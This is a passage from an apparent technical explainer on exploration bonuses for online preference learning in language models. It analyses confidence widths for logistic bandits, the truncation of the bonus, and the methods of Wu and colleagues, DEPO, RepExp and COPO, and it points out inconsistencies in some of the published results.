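The user also has to supply S, as is standard for logistic models. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026), a paper on logistic bandits, also assumes a known bound. With observed linear rewards, overstating the bound on the weights increases the width roughly in proportion, but with comparisons, raising S from 5 to 6 raises 1/κ from 150 to 405.

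### Sharper bounds for logistic models

The standard error implies that the number of comparisons should grow like 1/κ, but in Lemma 1 it grows like 1/κ² because the sample size scales with the square of the width. The proof gets this larger rate by combining the smallest slope, which occurs at the largest gap, with a noise level that only comparisons between nearly equal responses approach. No single comparison has both, since the slope and the variance of the outcome both equal p(1 − p).

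Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, exploit this. In a logistic bandit the learner picks one action with features φ and receives a reward of 1 with probability σ(φᵀθ⋆), and otherwise 0. (These papers write κ for what is 1/κ here.) They replace V_t with

H_t(θ) = λI + Σ σ′(φ_sᵀθ) φ_sφ_sᵀ,

which weights each observation by its variance. A thousand observations at even odds, with features of length 1, add 250 to H_t in their direction. A thousand observations at φᵀθ = 5 add only 6.6.

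Their new self-normalised inequality bounds the accumulated noise relative to H_t, and it relates to the earlier bound as Bernstein's inequality does to Hoeffding's. If λ is about d ln T, then √(g_tᵀH_t⁻¹g_t) stays of order √(d ln T), however small some of the variances are. Bounding the same quantity with the V_t version would add a factor of one over the square root of the smallest variance.

This improves the regret bound in two stages, ignoring constants and logarithms. The first optimistic algorithm for such models, by Filippi and colleagues (2010), had a bound of d√T/κ. Faury and colleagues reach d√(T/κ) with a modified version of it, and d√T + d²/κ with a second algorithm. For 10 features, S = 5 and a million rounds, these expressions come to 1.5 million, 120,000 and 25,000, and the worst possible regret is one million. The third bound has no κ in its leading term, but that term exceeds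 the d²/κ term only after about d²/κ² rounds, which is 2.3 million in this example.

Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2020), in *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, find that a flat reward function can even help. The leading term of their regret bound is d√(κ⋆T), where κ⋆ is the slope at the best action, and they prove a matching lower bound. In the long run the learner mostly plays actions close to the best one, and where the function is flat, small mistakes hardly change the probability of a reward. The factor 1/κ remains in a separate term for the early rounds, when the learner may try actions that are much worse than the best and whose rewards are almost always 0. Each such trial adds a lot of regret and teaches the learner little. Abeille and colleagues show that this phase is short for many, but not all, sets of actions. *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial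 Logistic Bandits* (2025) extends the improved leading term, again with a lower bound, to problems with more than two outcomes.

With the sharper confidence sets, searching over parameters is also no longer equivalent to adding a bonus. H_t(θ) changes with θ, so the set of plausible weights is no longer an ellipsoid and its best case has no simple formula. Abeille and colleagues search the set directly, which makes the analysis cleaner but requires non-convex optimisation. They also provide a convex relaxation that is practical when the number of actions is finite.

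These regret rates do not automatically carry over to RLHF, because they measure regret in the probability of a reward of 1, while RLHF usually measures it in the reward itself. Mistaking a reward gap of 5 for one of 6 changes the probability by 0.4 percentage points but the reward by 1. Chen and colleagues remove the exponential factor from reward regret by changing which responses the learner compares.

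### Reward functions without known features

The reward of a language model's response is unlikely to be linear in any features known in advance. A weaker assumption is that r⋆ belongs to a finite class of N candidate reward functions. The learner picks the maximum-likelihood candidate r̂_t and again needs a bound on how far the reward gaps under r̂_t can be from the true ones.

Fix one candidate r. Let p_s be the probability under r that the first response of pair s wins, and p⋆_s the true probability. The square root of the likelihood ratio between r and r⋆ on this comparison has expected value √(p_s p⋆_s) + √((1 − p_s)(1 − p⋆_s)), which is at most exp(−(p_s − p⋆_s)²/2). Multiplying over all comparisons so far, the quantity

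exp( ½ [ln-likelihood of r − ln-likelihood of r⋆] + ½ Σ (p_s − p⋆_s)² )

has an expected value of at most 1, however the learner chose the pairs. Markov's inequality, a union bound over the N candidates and the first-failure argument used for the ellipsoid then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the exponent never exceeds ln(N/δ) for any candidate in any round. The maximum-likelihood candidate fits the data at least as well as r⋆, so its term in square brackets is not negative. Its squared probability errors therefore add up to at most 2 ln(N/δ). An error in a gap is at most 1/κ times the error in the probability, which gives

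Σ (gap error on past pair s)² ≤ (2/κ²) ln(N/δ).

Zhang and colleagues use the likelihood ratio without the square root. This ratio has an expected value of exactly 1, so with probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's log-likelihood ever exceeds that of the true reward by more than ln(NT/δ).

A bound on past pairs says nothing yet about a new one. For that, Wu and colleagues define the ratio

U(x, y, y′) = max over r₁, r₂ of |D(x, y, y′)| / √( ξ + Σ D(x_s, y_s, y′_s)² ),

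where D is the gap between two responses according to r₁ minus the gap according to r₂, the sum runs over past pairs, and ξ is a small positive constant. The ratio is large when two candidates that nearly agree on all past pairs disagree on the new one. Suppose two candidates disagree by 0.8 on the new pair and ξ = 1. If they disagreed by 0.1 on each of 100 past pairs, their ratio is 0.57, and if they disagreed by 0.5 on each, it is 0.16.

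Both r̂_t and r⋆ are in the class, so they are one of the choices for r₁ and r₂. The error on the new pair is therefore at most U times √(ξ + total squared error on past pairs). Hence w·U is a valid bonus with

w² = ξ + (2/κ²) ln(N/δ).

Wu and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so S = 1, and bound the squared errors by 2e·ln(N/δ). Their constant, 2e, is about 5.4, while 2/κ² is about 52. Their last step divides by the slope once, although a squared error requires dividing by it twice, and an earlier step loses a factor of 2. With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and ξ = 1, correcting both errors raises the width from the earlier 16.8 to 29.5, which then holds for any number of rounds. The correction doesn't change how regret grows with T.

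The assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1 matters more. It implies that the best possible response beats the worst only 73% of the time, and it keeps 1/κ near 5. If rewards ranged from 0 to 5 instead, the width for the same million candidates would be about 870.

For linear rewards, U reduces to the elliptical form. Two candidates with weights θ₁ and θ₂ disagree on a pair by vᵀψ, where v = θ₁ − θ₂ has length at most 2S. So ξ is at least (ξ/4S²)‖v‖², and the denominator of U is at least √(vᵀVv), where V has the regulariser λ = ξ/(4S²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, vᵀψ is at most √(vᵀVv) · √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ). Dividing gives

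U(x, y, y′) ≤ √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ).

For general classes, the eluder dimension serves the same purpose as the elliptical potential lemma. It is the maximum of Σ min(1, U²) over all sequences of T pairs, where each U is computed from the pairs before it. For linear rewards, the lemma bounds this dimension by 2d ln(1 + T/(dλ)).

A finite class can have a very large eluder dimension. For example, a class might have a million candidates, each giving reward 1 to a different one of a million responses and 0 to the rest. Its size adds only about 14 to the logarithm in w². But the reward of every response stays uncertain until the learner has tried it, so the eluder dimension is close to a million when T is at least that large. A guarantee is useful only with both a small log N, which reflects how hard it is to estimate the reward on familiar pairs, and a small eluder dimension, which reflects how often unfamiliar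 pairs can turn up.

### Algorithm 1 of Wu and colleagues

Wu and colleagues build a complete online procedure from this bonus. Their Algorithm 1 takes a reward class, a reference policy and a KL coefficient β (they write η for 1/β). It starts from the reference policy, and round t goes as follows:

1. Draw a prompt x_t, and sample one response from the current policy π_t and the other from the previous policy π_{t−1}.
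2. Ask the preference oracle which response is better.
3. Fit r̂_t to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
4. Form the pair bonus b_t(x, y, y′) = min{1, w·U(x, y, y′)}, which stops at the largest possible reward gap. Average it over comparison responses from the current policy to get the optimistic reward r̃_t(x, y) = r̂_t(x, y) + E[b_t(x, y, y′)], with y′ drawn from π_t.
5. Let π_{t+1} be the policy that maximises the regularised objective under r̃_t. With a KL penalty, this is the closed-form policy from the derivation of DPO, with r̃_t as the reward.

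In the fourth step, U compares only candidates whose gaps on past pairs are close to those of r̂_t. The true reward is among them with high probability, so excluding the others shrinks the bonus but keeps it valid.

The average is a legitimate bonus even though no single response has an identifiable reward. For each comparison response y′, the pair bonus guarantees that

r̂_t(x, y) − r̂_t(x, y′) + b_t(x, y, y′) ≥ r⋆(x, y) − r⋆(x, y′).

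Averaging over y′ and rearranging gives r̃_t(x, y) ≥ r⋆(x, y) + c(x), where c(x) is the average of r̂_t(x, y′) − r⋆(x, y′). Since c(x) is the same for every response to the prompt, it doesn't affect the policy in the fifth step. The learner therefore acts as if it had an optimistic estimate of each response's reward.

The averaging also explains why the first step draws its two responses from different policies. The policy π_{t+1} relies on a bonus averaged over comparison responses from π_t. In the next round, the learner draws one response from π_{t+1} and the other from π_t, so it collects data on the kind of pair whose uncertainty went into the bonus. The sum of the squared bonuses is therefore at most about w² times the eluder dimension, and dividing it by β gives the order of the regret bound. Wu and colleagues prove the result for a family of penalties that includes the KL divergence.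 The choice of penalty affects the policy in the fifth step and a constant in the bound, but the bonus is the same for all penalties in the family.

The fourth step is the hardest to carry out because each value of U requires a search over pairs of reward functions, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge can be computationally demanding. Their simulation, with 10 actions and a linear reward in 25 dimensions, uses the elliptical form. It also replaces the average over comparison responses with a single comparison against the average features of the reference policy's responses. This shortcut is sound for linear rewards because the error in a response's reward relative to the average reward is also linear in the features. The resulting bonus is never larger than the average of the pair bonuses over the same comparison responses.

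This simulation uses a multiplier of 0.1. Lemma 1 of Zhang and colleagues, with 25 features, S = λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, gives a width of up to about 56 after 1,000 comparisons. With the smaller multiplier, the bonus still favours less familiar responses, but the theory no longer guarantees that it covers the error.

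## Why is the bonus truncated?

The pair bonus in Wu and colleagues' Algorithm 1 is b = min{1, w·U}, where U measures how unfamiliar the pair is and w² = 4e·ln(NT/δ). The widths that theory prescribes are so large that most bonuses equal the cap of 1 rather than w·U.

### The largest possible error

The error in an estimated reward gap is at most w·U with high probability. The reward scale also limits this error, and that limit always holds. The smaller of two valid limits is also valid, so capping the bonus at the largest possible error keeps the learner optimistic and removes only the part that no actual error could reach.

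The right value for that cap depends on what the bonus covers. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for a learner that observes rewards directly. The true reward and its estimate both lie between 0 and 1, so the error can't exceed 1 and a cap of 1 is right. A reward gap, however, lies between −1 and 1, so the error can reach 2 if the estimated gap is −1 and the true gap is 1. A cap of 1 is therefore too small for pairs, but Wu and colleagues use it without checking it in their proof.

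The size of the cap can matter. Take β = 0.05 and two responses, A with a true reward of 0.2 and B with a true reward of 1. The reference policy produces B with probability e^(−14), about once in 1.2 million responses. The learner has only compared A with itself, so its estimates could be anything, say 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B. The true gap of 0.8 multiplies B's odds by e^16, so the best policy produces B 88% of the time. With a cap of 1, the learner puts B ahead by only 0.3 after adding the bonus. This multiplies B's odds by e^6, to about 1 in 3,000, so at two responses per round the learner waits around 1,500 rounds to see B. With a cap of 2, it puts B ahead by 1.3 and tries it in the next round.

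Raising the cap on the bonus from 1 to 2 doesn't weaken the regret bound. The bound relies on the squared bonus being at most w²·min{1, U²}, which holds with a cap of 2 whenever w is at least 2.

### What one round can add to the regret bound

The definition of the eluder dimension sums min{1, U²} over all rounds. This cap is separate from the cap on the bonus. With w = 14.4, the bonus reaches 1 when U is about 0.07, but the sum counts U² in full until U reaches 1.

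Without the cap on each term, the sum would depend heavily on ξ, the small constant that keeps the denominator of U positive. If ξ = 0.01 and two candidates disagree by 1 on a pair unrelated to any past comparison, U² is 100. Comparing that pair once lowers U² to 0.99. Ten such pairs, unrelated to one another and each compared once, would add 1,000 to the uncapped sum but only 10 to the capped one.

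For linear rewards, the cap also removes the elliptical potential lemma's requirement that λ be at least 1, which ensured that no coverage term ψᵀV⁻¹ψ could exceed 1. Since min{1, z} ≤ 2 ln(1 + z) for every z ≥ 0, the capped terms satisfy the same logarithmic bound for any positive λ.

The analysis can count an unfamiliar pair as at most 1 because its squared bonus can't exceed the square of the cap. The regret bound then includes up to w² for that round, which is still far more than the squared bonus.

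### Problems with several steps

In a conversation of several turns, each response affects what happens later, so the learner has to estimate the expected sum of current and future rewards, called the value. It works backwards from the last step. At each earlier step, it fits a regression whose target is the immediate reward plus the optimistic value of the next step, so the target includes bonuses from later steps.

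The confidence width of a regression grows with the range of its target. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the bonus for an unfamiliar action is five times the target's range. At the last step, the bonus is 5, so the optimistic value can reach 6. One step earlier, the target can reach 7, so the bonus can reach 35 and the value 42. One step before that, the value can reach 258, although three steps can earn at most 3. If the learner caps each value at the largest total reward still obtainable, the values can reach only 1, 2 and 3.

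*Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) shows why this cap is safe. If an optimistic prediction exceeds the largest possible value, clipping lowers it to a number that is still at least the true value. Otherwise, clipping doesn't change the prediction. The remaining error is at most twice the clipped bonus.

Whether truncation is necessary depends on the problem. *Warm-up Free Policy Optimization* (Cassel and Rosenberg, 2024) shows that a learner with a small, finite number of states can do without it, because the bonus only has to cover errors in predicting true values, which never exceed the number of steps. This argument fails when the transitions are linear in known features, because the usual regression can return "probabilities" that are negative or add up to more than 1. Errors may then grow exponentially with the number of steps.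 Truncation allows a different proof because it keeps the size of the values from depending on the size of the bonuses. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) truncates for the same reason, but notes that the truncated values may not be the values of any policy in any environment.

The regression target is also computed from the data used to fit the regression, so the error bound must hold for every value function the algorithm might produce. These functions must therefore belong to a class that a limited number of parameters can describe. In *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), describing the clipped value functions takes on the order of d² parameters for d features, plus those of the policy, and the size of the bonus enters the bound only through a logarithm.

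Truncation can also make the class much larger. Some algorithms build their policy from the sum of all past value estimates. A sum of a thousand linear functions can be described by d weights, but this is no longer true if each function is truncated first. *Rate-Optimal Policy Optimization for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2023) removes the truncation by adding an initial exploration phase that ignores reward. Cassel and Rosenberg instead shrink the features φ by multiplying them by σ(ln K − w·√(φᵀV⁻¹φ)), where K is the number of episodes. With 10,000 episodes, the factor is 0.9997 when the error bound w·√(φᵀV⁻¹φ) is 1, one half when it is 9.2, and 0.003 when it is 15. The estimate for a poorly covered action therefore shrinks towards zero, which is optimistic in their setting because the learner is minimising losses. Their method also improves the regret bound from √(H⁷d⁴K) to √(H⁴d³K),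 ignoring logarithms, where H is the number of steps.

None of this applies to Wu and colleagues' algorithm, which treats a whole response as a single action. Zhao and colleagues also give a multi-step algorithm, which restricts the fitted value functions to between 0 and 1 and caps each step's bonus at 1. The optimistic value, which is the sum of the two, has no cap of its own but is therefore at most 2 at every step.

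### How large the theoretical bonuses are

With 1,000 candidate reward functions, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, ln(NT/δ) is 19.1, so w² is about 208 and w is 14.4. If the learner compares the same pair n times, U falls to about 1/√n, so w·U stays above 1 for the first 208 comparisons. With the corrected width derived earlier from the likelihood ratio, it stays above 1 for about 513. Even if all 10,000 comparisons went to this pair, its bonus would still be 0.14.

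A language model's comparisons rarely repeat, so the learner has to generalise between them. Suppose the 1,000 candidates are linear in 10 features, with λ = 1. The determinant argument used for the elliptical potential lemma then shows that w·U can exceed 1 in at most about 14,400 rounds. This limit is above the 10,000 rounds available, so it doesn't rule out a bonus at the cap in every round. The regret bound is correspondingly weak. At β = 0.05, 4w²/β times the eluder dimension is about 2.3 million, or 230 per round, even though rewards lie between 0 and 1.

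With more features, the numbers become larger still. Zhang and colleagues represent each response by 512 features taken from the language model itself. To evaluate the bonus from their Lemma 1, take a largest reward gap of S = 1, λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and a leading constant of 1. Assume also that 10,000 comparisons, each with a feature difference of length 1, have covered all directions evenly:

1. Each direction has received 10,000/512 ≈ 19.5 units of data, so V is 20.5 times the identity matrix, and the coverage term √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ) is 1/√20.5 ≈ 0.22.
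2. The logarithm in the width is 256 · ln 20.5 + ln 20 ≈ 777, so the noise term is √(2 · 777) ≈ 39.4. Adding √λ·S = 1 gives 40.4.
3. Dividing by the logistic slope κ ≈ 0.197 gives a width of about 205.
4. The bonus is 205 × 0.22 ≈ 45.

No reward gap in this example exceeds 1, so no error exceeds 2. The bonus of 45 is more than 20 times the largest possible error, even though the data cover this pair as well as any other. Without the logistic factor 1/κ, the bonus would still be 8.9. With even coverage, the formula gives a bonus below 2 only after about 18 million comparisons.

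Most of the excess arises because the bound has to hold for every pair at once. For one pair fixed in advance, the standard error of the estimated gap after these 10,000 comparisons is about 0.4. For a pair whose features line up with the estimation error, the typical error is about √512 ≈ 23 times larger, or roughly 9. An optimistic learner chooses the response with the highest sum of estimate and bonus, so it can't treat the resulting pair as fixed in advance.

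### What the size of the bonus does to the policy

Under a KL penalty, a difference in bonus acts on the policy just as a reward gap does, multiplying the odds of one response against another by exp(difference/β):

| Difference in bonus | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 22,000 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| 2 | 55 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 45 | 1.2 × 10³⁹ | about 10¹⁹⁵ | about 10³⁹¹ |

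Measuring a bonus in units of β is therefore more useful than measuring it against the reward range. At β = 0.05, a bonus of 1 is 20 units and multiplies the odds by e^20, which is enough to give even odds to a kind of response that the reference policy produces once in 485 million tries. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the bonus is still 0.14 after 10,000 comparisons of one pair, which multiplies the odds by about 18. Reducing the bonus to β would take about 83,000 comparisons.

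An uncapped bonus can also lower the objective J directly. Suppose a response has a reference probability of e^(−100), which is typical for a text of about a hundred words, and its bonus is 45 higher than that of any other response. At β = 0.05, its odds rise by a factor of e^900, so the policy produces it almost every time. The KL penalty is then 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is five times the largest possible reward. With a cap of 2, the factor is at most e^40, and the response's probability stays negligible. The learner should therefore apply the cap when it trains the policy, as well as in the proof.

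### When every bonus reaches the cap

If the theoretical bonus is 45 even for well-covered pairs, nearly all pairs are at the cap. A learner that observes rewards directly then adds the same bonus to every response, so the bonus has no effect on its policy. Its exploration is therefore passive, even though its reward estimates are formally optimistic.

The pair version retains a little more. A response compared with itself has a gap of zero and needs no bonus, so with a cap of 1 the pair bonus is 0 when the two responses are identical and 1 otherwise. Algorithm 1 averages it over comparison responses from the current policy, which gives

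E[b_t(x, y, y′)] = 1 − π_t(y | x).

This bonus depends on how rare a response is under the current policy rather than on uncertainty given the data. A response that the policy produces 90% of the time gets a bonus of 0.1, and one that it produces 0.1% of the time gets 0.999. At β = 0.05, this difference multiplies the rare response's odds by about 60 million.

With only a few possible responses, this can make the policy swing back and forth. Suppose A and B have equal estimated rewards and the reference policy produces A 90% of the time. In the first update, the bonuses are 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, and the new policy is about a million times as likely to produce B as A. In the next update, the bonuses are reversed and the policy returns to A. Since Algorithm 1 draws one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy, it then compares A with B in almost every round. The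 swings therefore generate informative data, and the KL penalty for moving to B is only 0.05 · ln 10 ≈ 0.12. After about 208 comparisons, the bonus starts to fall below the cap.

The effect disappears for long texts because each response has such a tiny probability that 1 − π_t(y | x) is practically 1 for all of them, which makes the bonus constant again. The elliptical bonus does slightly better because it treats similar texts alike. In the 512-feature example, the bonus is 45 times the length of the feature difference, so it reaches the cap of 1 once that length exceeds 0.022. The averaged bonus is then close to the share of the policy's responses that differ from y by more than 0.022. This favours responses unlike the policy's usual ones, but past comparisons influence little except the threshold.

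### Capping the reward or shrinking the multiplier

The learner can cap the optimistic reward instead of the bonus. When it observes rewards directly, it uses min{1, r̂ + w·U}, which is still optimistic because the true reward never exceeds 1. For pairs of responses, it caps the optimistic gap r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′) + w·U at 1 and then averages over y′. No true gap exceeds 1, so this is optimistic too, and the learner doesn't have to choose between a bonus cap of 1 and one of 2.

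Both caps preserve the guarantee, but they lead to very different policies when uncertainty is high everywhere. Suppose a learner that observes rewards estimates them at 0.9 and 0.1 for two responses, and w·U exceeds 1 for both. Capping the bonus gives optimistic rewards of 1.9 and 1.1. At β = 0.05, the learner multiplies the first response's odds over the second by e^16, or about 9 million, as it would without any bonus. Capping the optimistic reward gives 1 for both responses, so the learner ignores its estimates and returns to the reference policy. This is reasonable if the estimates are worthless, but it discards good estimates if w·U is 100 times the typical error.

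Shrinking the multiplier preserves the differences between bonuses that either cap erases, so pairs with less data still get larger bonuses. In the 512-feature example, reducing the multiplier from 205 to 3.6 would give a bonus of 0.8, about two standard errors for a pair fixed in advance. But there would no longer be a proof that the bonus covers the error on the responses the learner selects, and adding a cap wouldn't restore one.

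The experiments in both papers do this. The formula Wu and colleagues give for their simulation has a multiplier of 0.1 and no cap. Zhang and colleagues rescale the multiplier so that a typical bonus is 0.02, less than 1/2,000 of the 45 calculated above. They also tried 0.1 and 0.01, and chose 0.02 because it gave the best training trend on both tasks. Their regret theorem applies only to the theoretical width.

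Zhang and colleagues' training objective has no explicit cap, but it puts the bonus inside a logistic function, whose value can't exceed 1, which limits how much any bonus can add to the objective. The theoretical bonus of 45 is unusable there because the function's slope at that value is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, so the exploration term would have practically no influence on the policy.

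## Can the theoretical bonus be computed from a language model's own features?

The theoretical confidence width is far too large for a language model, but the coverage term √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ) can be computed from just a feature vector for each response and a running covariance matrix. A language model already produces candidate features. For every token (a word or part of a word), its last layer outputs a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that the model uses to predict the next token.

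### From a response to 512 numbers

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, turn these hidden states into features in three steps:

1. Run the prompt and response through the model, and average the last-layer hidden states over the response's tokens.
2. Multiply the average by a sparse random matrix, which reduces it to 512 numbers. Random projections of this kind roughly preserve the distances between vectors.
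3. Subtract the mean over all sampled responses to the same prompt, which removes what those responses have in common.

The method needed more than twice as many samples to find a correct answer when it used the hidden state of the last or second-to-last token instead of averaging.

Their tasks were mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. For most tasks, they generated 6,400 responses per question. Their algorithm, RepExp, then picked responses one at a time, always taking the one with the largest φᵀV⁻¹φ given those already picked. This quantity is the square of the coverage term, so it ranks responses in the same order. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, the number of responses to check before finding a correct one improved by about 50% on four of the five tasks.

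The weakest models gained nothing from RepExp or did worse with it. It also failed to help when the responses came from high-temperature sampling, which makes each token more random. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent responses look novel in hidden-state space without being correct. An optimistic learner can tolerate some incoherent responses, because comparisons soon lower its estimate of any particular kind of nonsense. But each new kind requires more comparisons, and a 512-dimensional space has room for many kinds.

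They also added the bonus to the correctness reward during reinforcement learning. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, a model trained with the bonus did as well with 80 attempts per problem as one trained without it did with 256. However, this version resets the covariance matrix for every training batch, so its bonus measures how much a response differs from others in the same batch, not how little the past data reveal about it. The result supports using hidden states to measure variety, but it doesn't test whether the coverage term tracks the error of a reward estimate.

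### DEPO's bonus

Zhang and colleagues use the same features for preference learning in DEPO (Data-dependent Exploration for Preference Optimization). The features come from the frozen reference model, so pairs from different rounds remain comparable. They also subtract each prompt's mean, but this has no effect on pairs because the mean cancels in the feature difference ψ.

After each comparison, DEPO updates the inverse covariance directly with the Sherman–Morrison formula:

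V_{t+1}⁻¹ = V_t⁻¹ − V_t⁻¹ψψᵀV_t⁻¹ / (1 + ψᵀV_t⁻¹ψ).

This takes on the order of d² operations, while inverting the matrix from scratch takes on the order of d³. With 512 features, that is roughly 500 times fewer operations.

The theoretical width disappears at this point. In its place, DEPO uses

γ_t = c_b / (r̄_t + ε),

where r̄_t is the median coverage term of the stored pairs, ε is a small constant and c_b is a number that the user picks. With their choice of c_b = 0.02, a pair's bonus is about 0.02 times the ratio of its coverage term to the median. In the earlier 512-feature example, this makes the multiplier about 0.09 instead of 205.

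Unlike the theoretical bonus, DEPO's typical bonus doesn't shrink as data accumulate. Better coverage lowers the median, which raises the multiplier, so a typical bonus is still 0.02 after a million comparisons. The bonus ranks pairs by how unfamiliar they are, but its size doesn't indicate how large the remaining error might be.

### A fixed bonus inside the loss

In the version that Zhang and colleagues analyse, the exploration term is an average of σ(β·m + b) over fresh responses y from the policy being trained, where m is the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) of y minus that of a comparison response y′. The policy can raise this average by producing more responses with large bonuses, as optimism requires.

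Generating fresh responses throughout training takes time, so the practical version uses stored pairs. It maximises

Σ log σ(β·m_s) + α Σ σ(u_s + b_s), with u_s = β log( π(y′_s | x_s) / π_ref(y′_s | x_s) ),

where m_s is the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's, y′_s is the stored response from the sampling policy, and α is the exploration weight. The first sum is the usual DPO objective. In the second, b_s is a constant, because the stored pair and the covariance matrix don't depend on the policy being trained. The gradient of the second sum for one pair is

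αβ · σ′(u_s + b_s) · ∇ log π(y′_s | x_s).

This term raises the probability of y′_s even without a bonus, whether that response won or lost its comparison. The bonus changes only the strength of this increase. The slope σ′ is largest at zero and falls off on both sides, so adding b_s increases the slope when u_s is below −b_s/2 and decreases it otherwise. With b_s = 0.02 and the default β = 0.03, the boundary is a log-ratio of −0.33, so the bonus strengthens the increase when the policy gives y′_s less than about 72% of its reference probability and weakens it otherwise. The table shows the bonus's effect at β = 0.03, including for a pair whose coverage term is ten times the median.

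| Log-ratio of the stored response | Effect of a bonus of 0.02 | Effect of a bonus of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +1.3% | +13% |
| 0 | −0.01% | −1.0% |
| +50 | −1.3% | −12% |

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every log-ratio is zero. The bonus then slightly reduces every weight, most of all for the least familiar pairs. Later, it gives extra support to unfamiliar responses that the policy is moving away from. This fits one of Zhang and colleagues' aims, to stop the policy from abandoning responses on little evidence. But the bonus also weakens the push towards unfamiliar responses that the policy has come to favour, whereas optimism would strengthen it.

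The effect is also small. A bonus of 0.02 can change a gradient weight by at most about 2%, whatever the log-ratio, because the logarithm of σ′ never changes faster than its argument. If the same bonus were added directly to the reward, it would multiply a response's odds by exp(0.02/0.03), or about 1.9.

The published formula may not match the code. The log-ratio of y′ has a minus sign in the analysed version, so the policy improves the term by making y′ less likely, but the sign is positive in the practical version. Restoring the minus sign would reverse the direction of the push and swap the cases in which the bonus strengthens it, but the 2% limit would stay the same.

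### DEPO's ablations and coverage

Zhang and colleagues chose c_b = 0.02 based on an "effective comparison ratio" during training instead of final scores. According to the formula, raising c_b from 0.01, the smallest value they tried, to 0.02 changes a typical pair's weight by at most 1%, so it is hard to attribute a visible difference to the bonus. They report no run with c_b = 0. The nearest equivalent is Chen and colleagues' method POPO, whose exploration term has the same form without the bonus. DEPO's final win rates are 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points higher than POPO's.

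The exploration weight α seems to matter more. This table gives results after three rounds, with average rewards from the same preference model that labelled the training data:

| Exploration weight | Win rate, training-like prompts | Average reward | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √T/10 | 72.2 | −3.89 | 90.2 | −1.06 |
| √T (default) | 74.1 | −1.94 | 92.8 | 0.66 |
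| 2√T | 72.4 | −3.54 | 89.6 | −1.33 |
| Plain online DPO | 72.5 | −2.36 | 91.2 | −0.02 |

Setting α to zero gives plain DPO, so a small weight should give results close to DPO's. Instead, the run at √T/10 has an average reward 1.5 below DPO's on the training-like prompts and about 1 below on AlpacaEval. Zhang and colleagues say that raising α from zero improves performance, but here it first seems to make performance much worse. Noise between runs may partly explain this, since the default sampling setup has an average reward of 0.66 in the main results but 0.21 in a separate comparison of samplers. In any case, α scales the whole exploration term, most of which would be there without any bonus.

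The coverage measurements are more relevant to exploration. Zhang and colleagues computed the covariance of the feature differences that each method collected, then used it to calculate an effective dimension, (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²). This ranges from 1, if the data all lie along one direction, to 512, if they cover all directions evenly. They report that the effective dimension, as a fraction of 512, was 0.81 for DEPO, 0.77 for POPO and 0.73 for DPO, and that the ten best-covered directions accounted for 59% of the total for DEPO and 69% for DPO.

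These two sets of figures contradict each other. If ten eigenvalues make up 59% of the total, their squares add up to at least 0.59²/10 ≈ 0.035 of the squared total. The effective dimension is then at most 1/0.035 ≈ 29, which is 6% of 512, not 81%. Both measures favour DEPO, so the ordering may still be right, but at least one of them doesn't match its stated definition.

If the shares are correct, DEPO's regret bound is larger than the worst-case rate, ignoring constants and logarithms. The 50 best-covered directions account for 72% of DEPO's total, which leaves an average of at most 0.0006 for each of the other 462. The bound assumes that every direction receives at least γ, so γ can't exceed 0.0006. The exploration term √(dT/γ) is then at least 920√T, while the worst-case rate d√T is 512√T.

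### What linear rewards on frozen features leave out

If the features are averaged hidden states and the reward is linear in them, responses with nearly the same average have nearly the same reward. Suppose two 500-token solutions differ only in the final digit of the answer. Only the last few hidden states differ, so the averages differ by a few parts in 500. The coverage term is then close to zero, so the bonus is small, as it would be for a well-understood pair, even though one solution is right and the other is wrong.

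The random projection may do less harm. In general, a reward that is linear in 4,096 numbers isn't linear in 512 random combinations of them. But if the feature differences lie mostly along a few dozen directions, as the eigenvalue shares suggest, 512 random combinations preserve nearly all of their information.

Frozen features also prevent the learner from improving its measure of similarity. The reference model learned its features by predicting the next token, and preference training may teach the policy distinctions that these features barely capture. Recomputing features with the updated model would let the bonus reflect those distinctions. But the old entries in V would then come from a different feature space, so the learner would have to recompute the features of every stored response.

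Lemma 1 of Zhang and colleagues bounds the error of a logistic regression fitted to ψ, but DEPO never runs this regression. Its reward estimate is the policy's own log-ratio, which depends on all the network's weights. The proof treats the two estimates as the same. So even the theoretical bonus would have a guarantee only for the regression, and the tuned bonus has no guarantee for either estimate.

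### Counting responses that never repeat

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, replace the covariance matrix with a count. As with separate actions, the coverage term is 1/√(N + λ) if every prompt–response pair has its own feature and the data are observations of single responses. Here N is the number of times the pair has appeared. Their method, COPO, maximises

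−L_DPO(π) + α E[ 1/√(N(x, y) + λ) ],

with y drawn from π. The policy can increase the second term by producing rarely seen responses, so this bonus does favour novelty.

Counts lose information when the data are comparisons. In the earlier four-response example, the learner compared A with B 1,000 times and C with D 1,000 times. A count-based bonus would be about 0.03 for each response, even though no comparison links A to C. The regret proof has a related flaw, because it applies the elliptical potential lemma to the features of single responses while its covariance matrix accumulates feature differences. If the policy always gives the same response, the differences are zero and the matrix never grows, so the sum that the lemma is supposed to bound increases in proportion to T.

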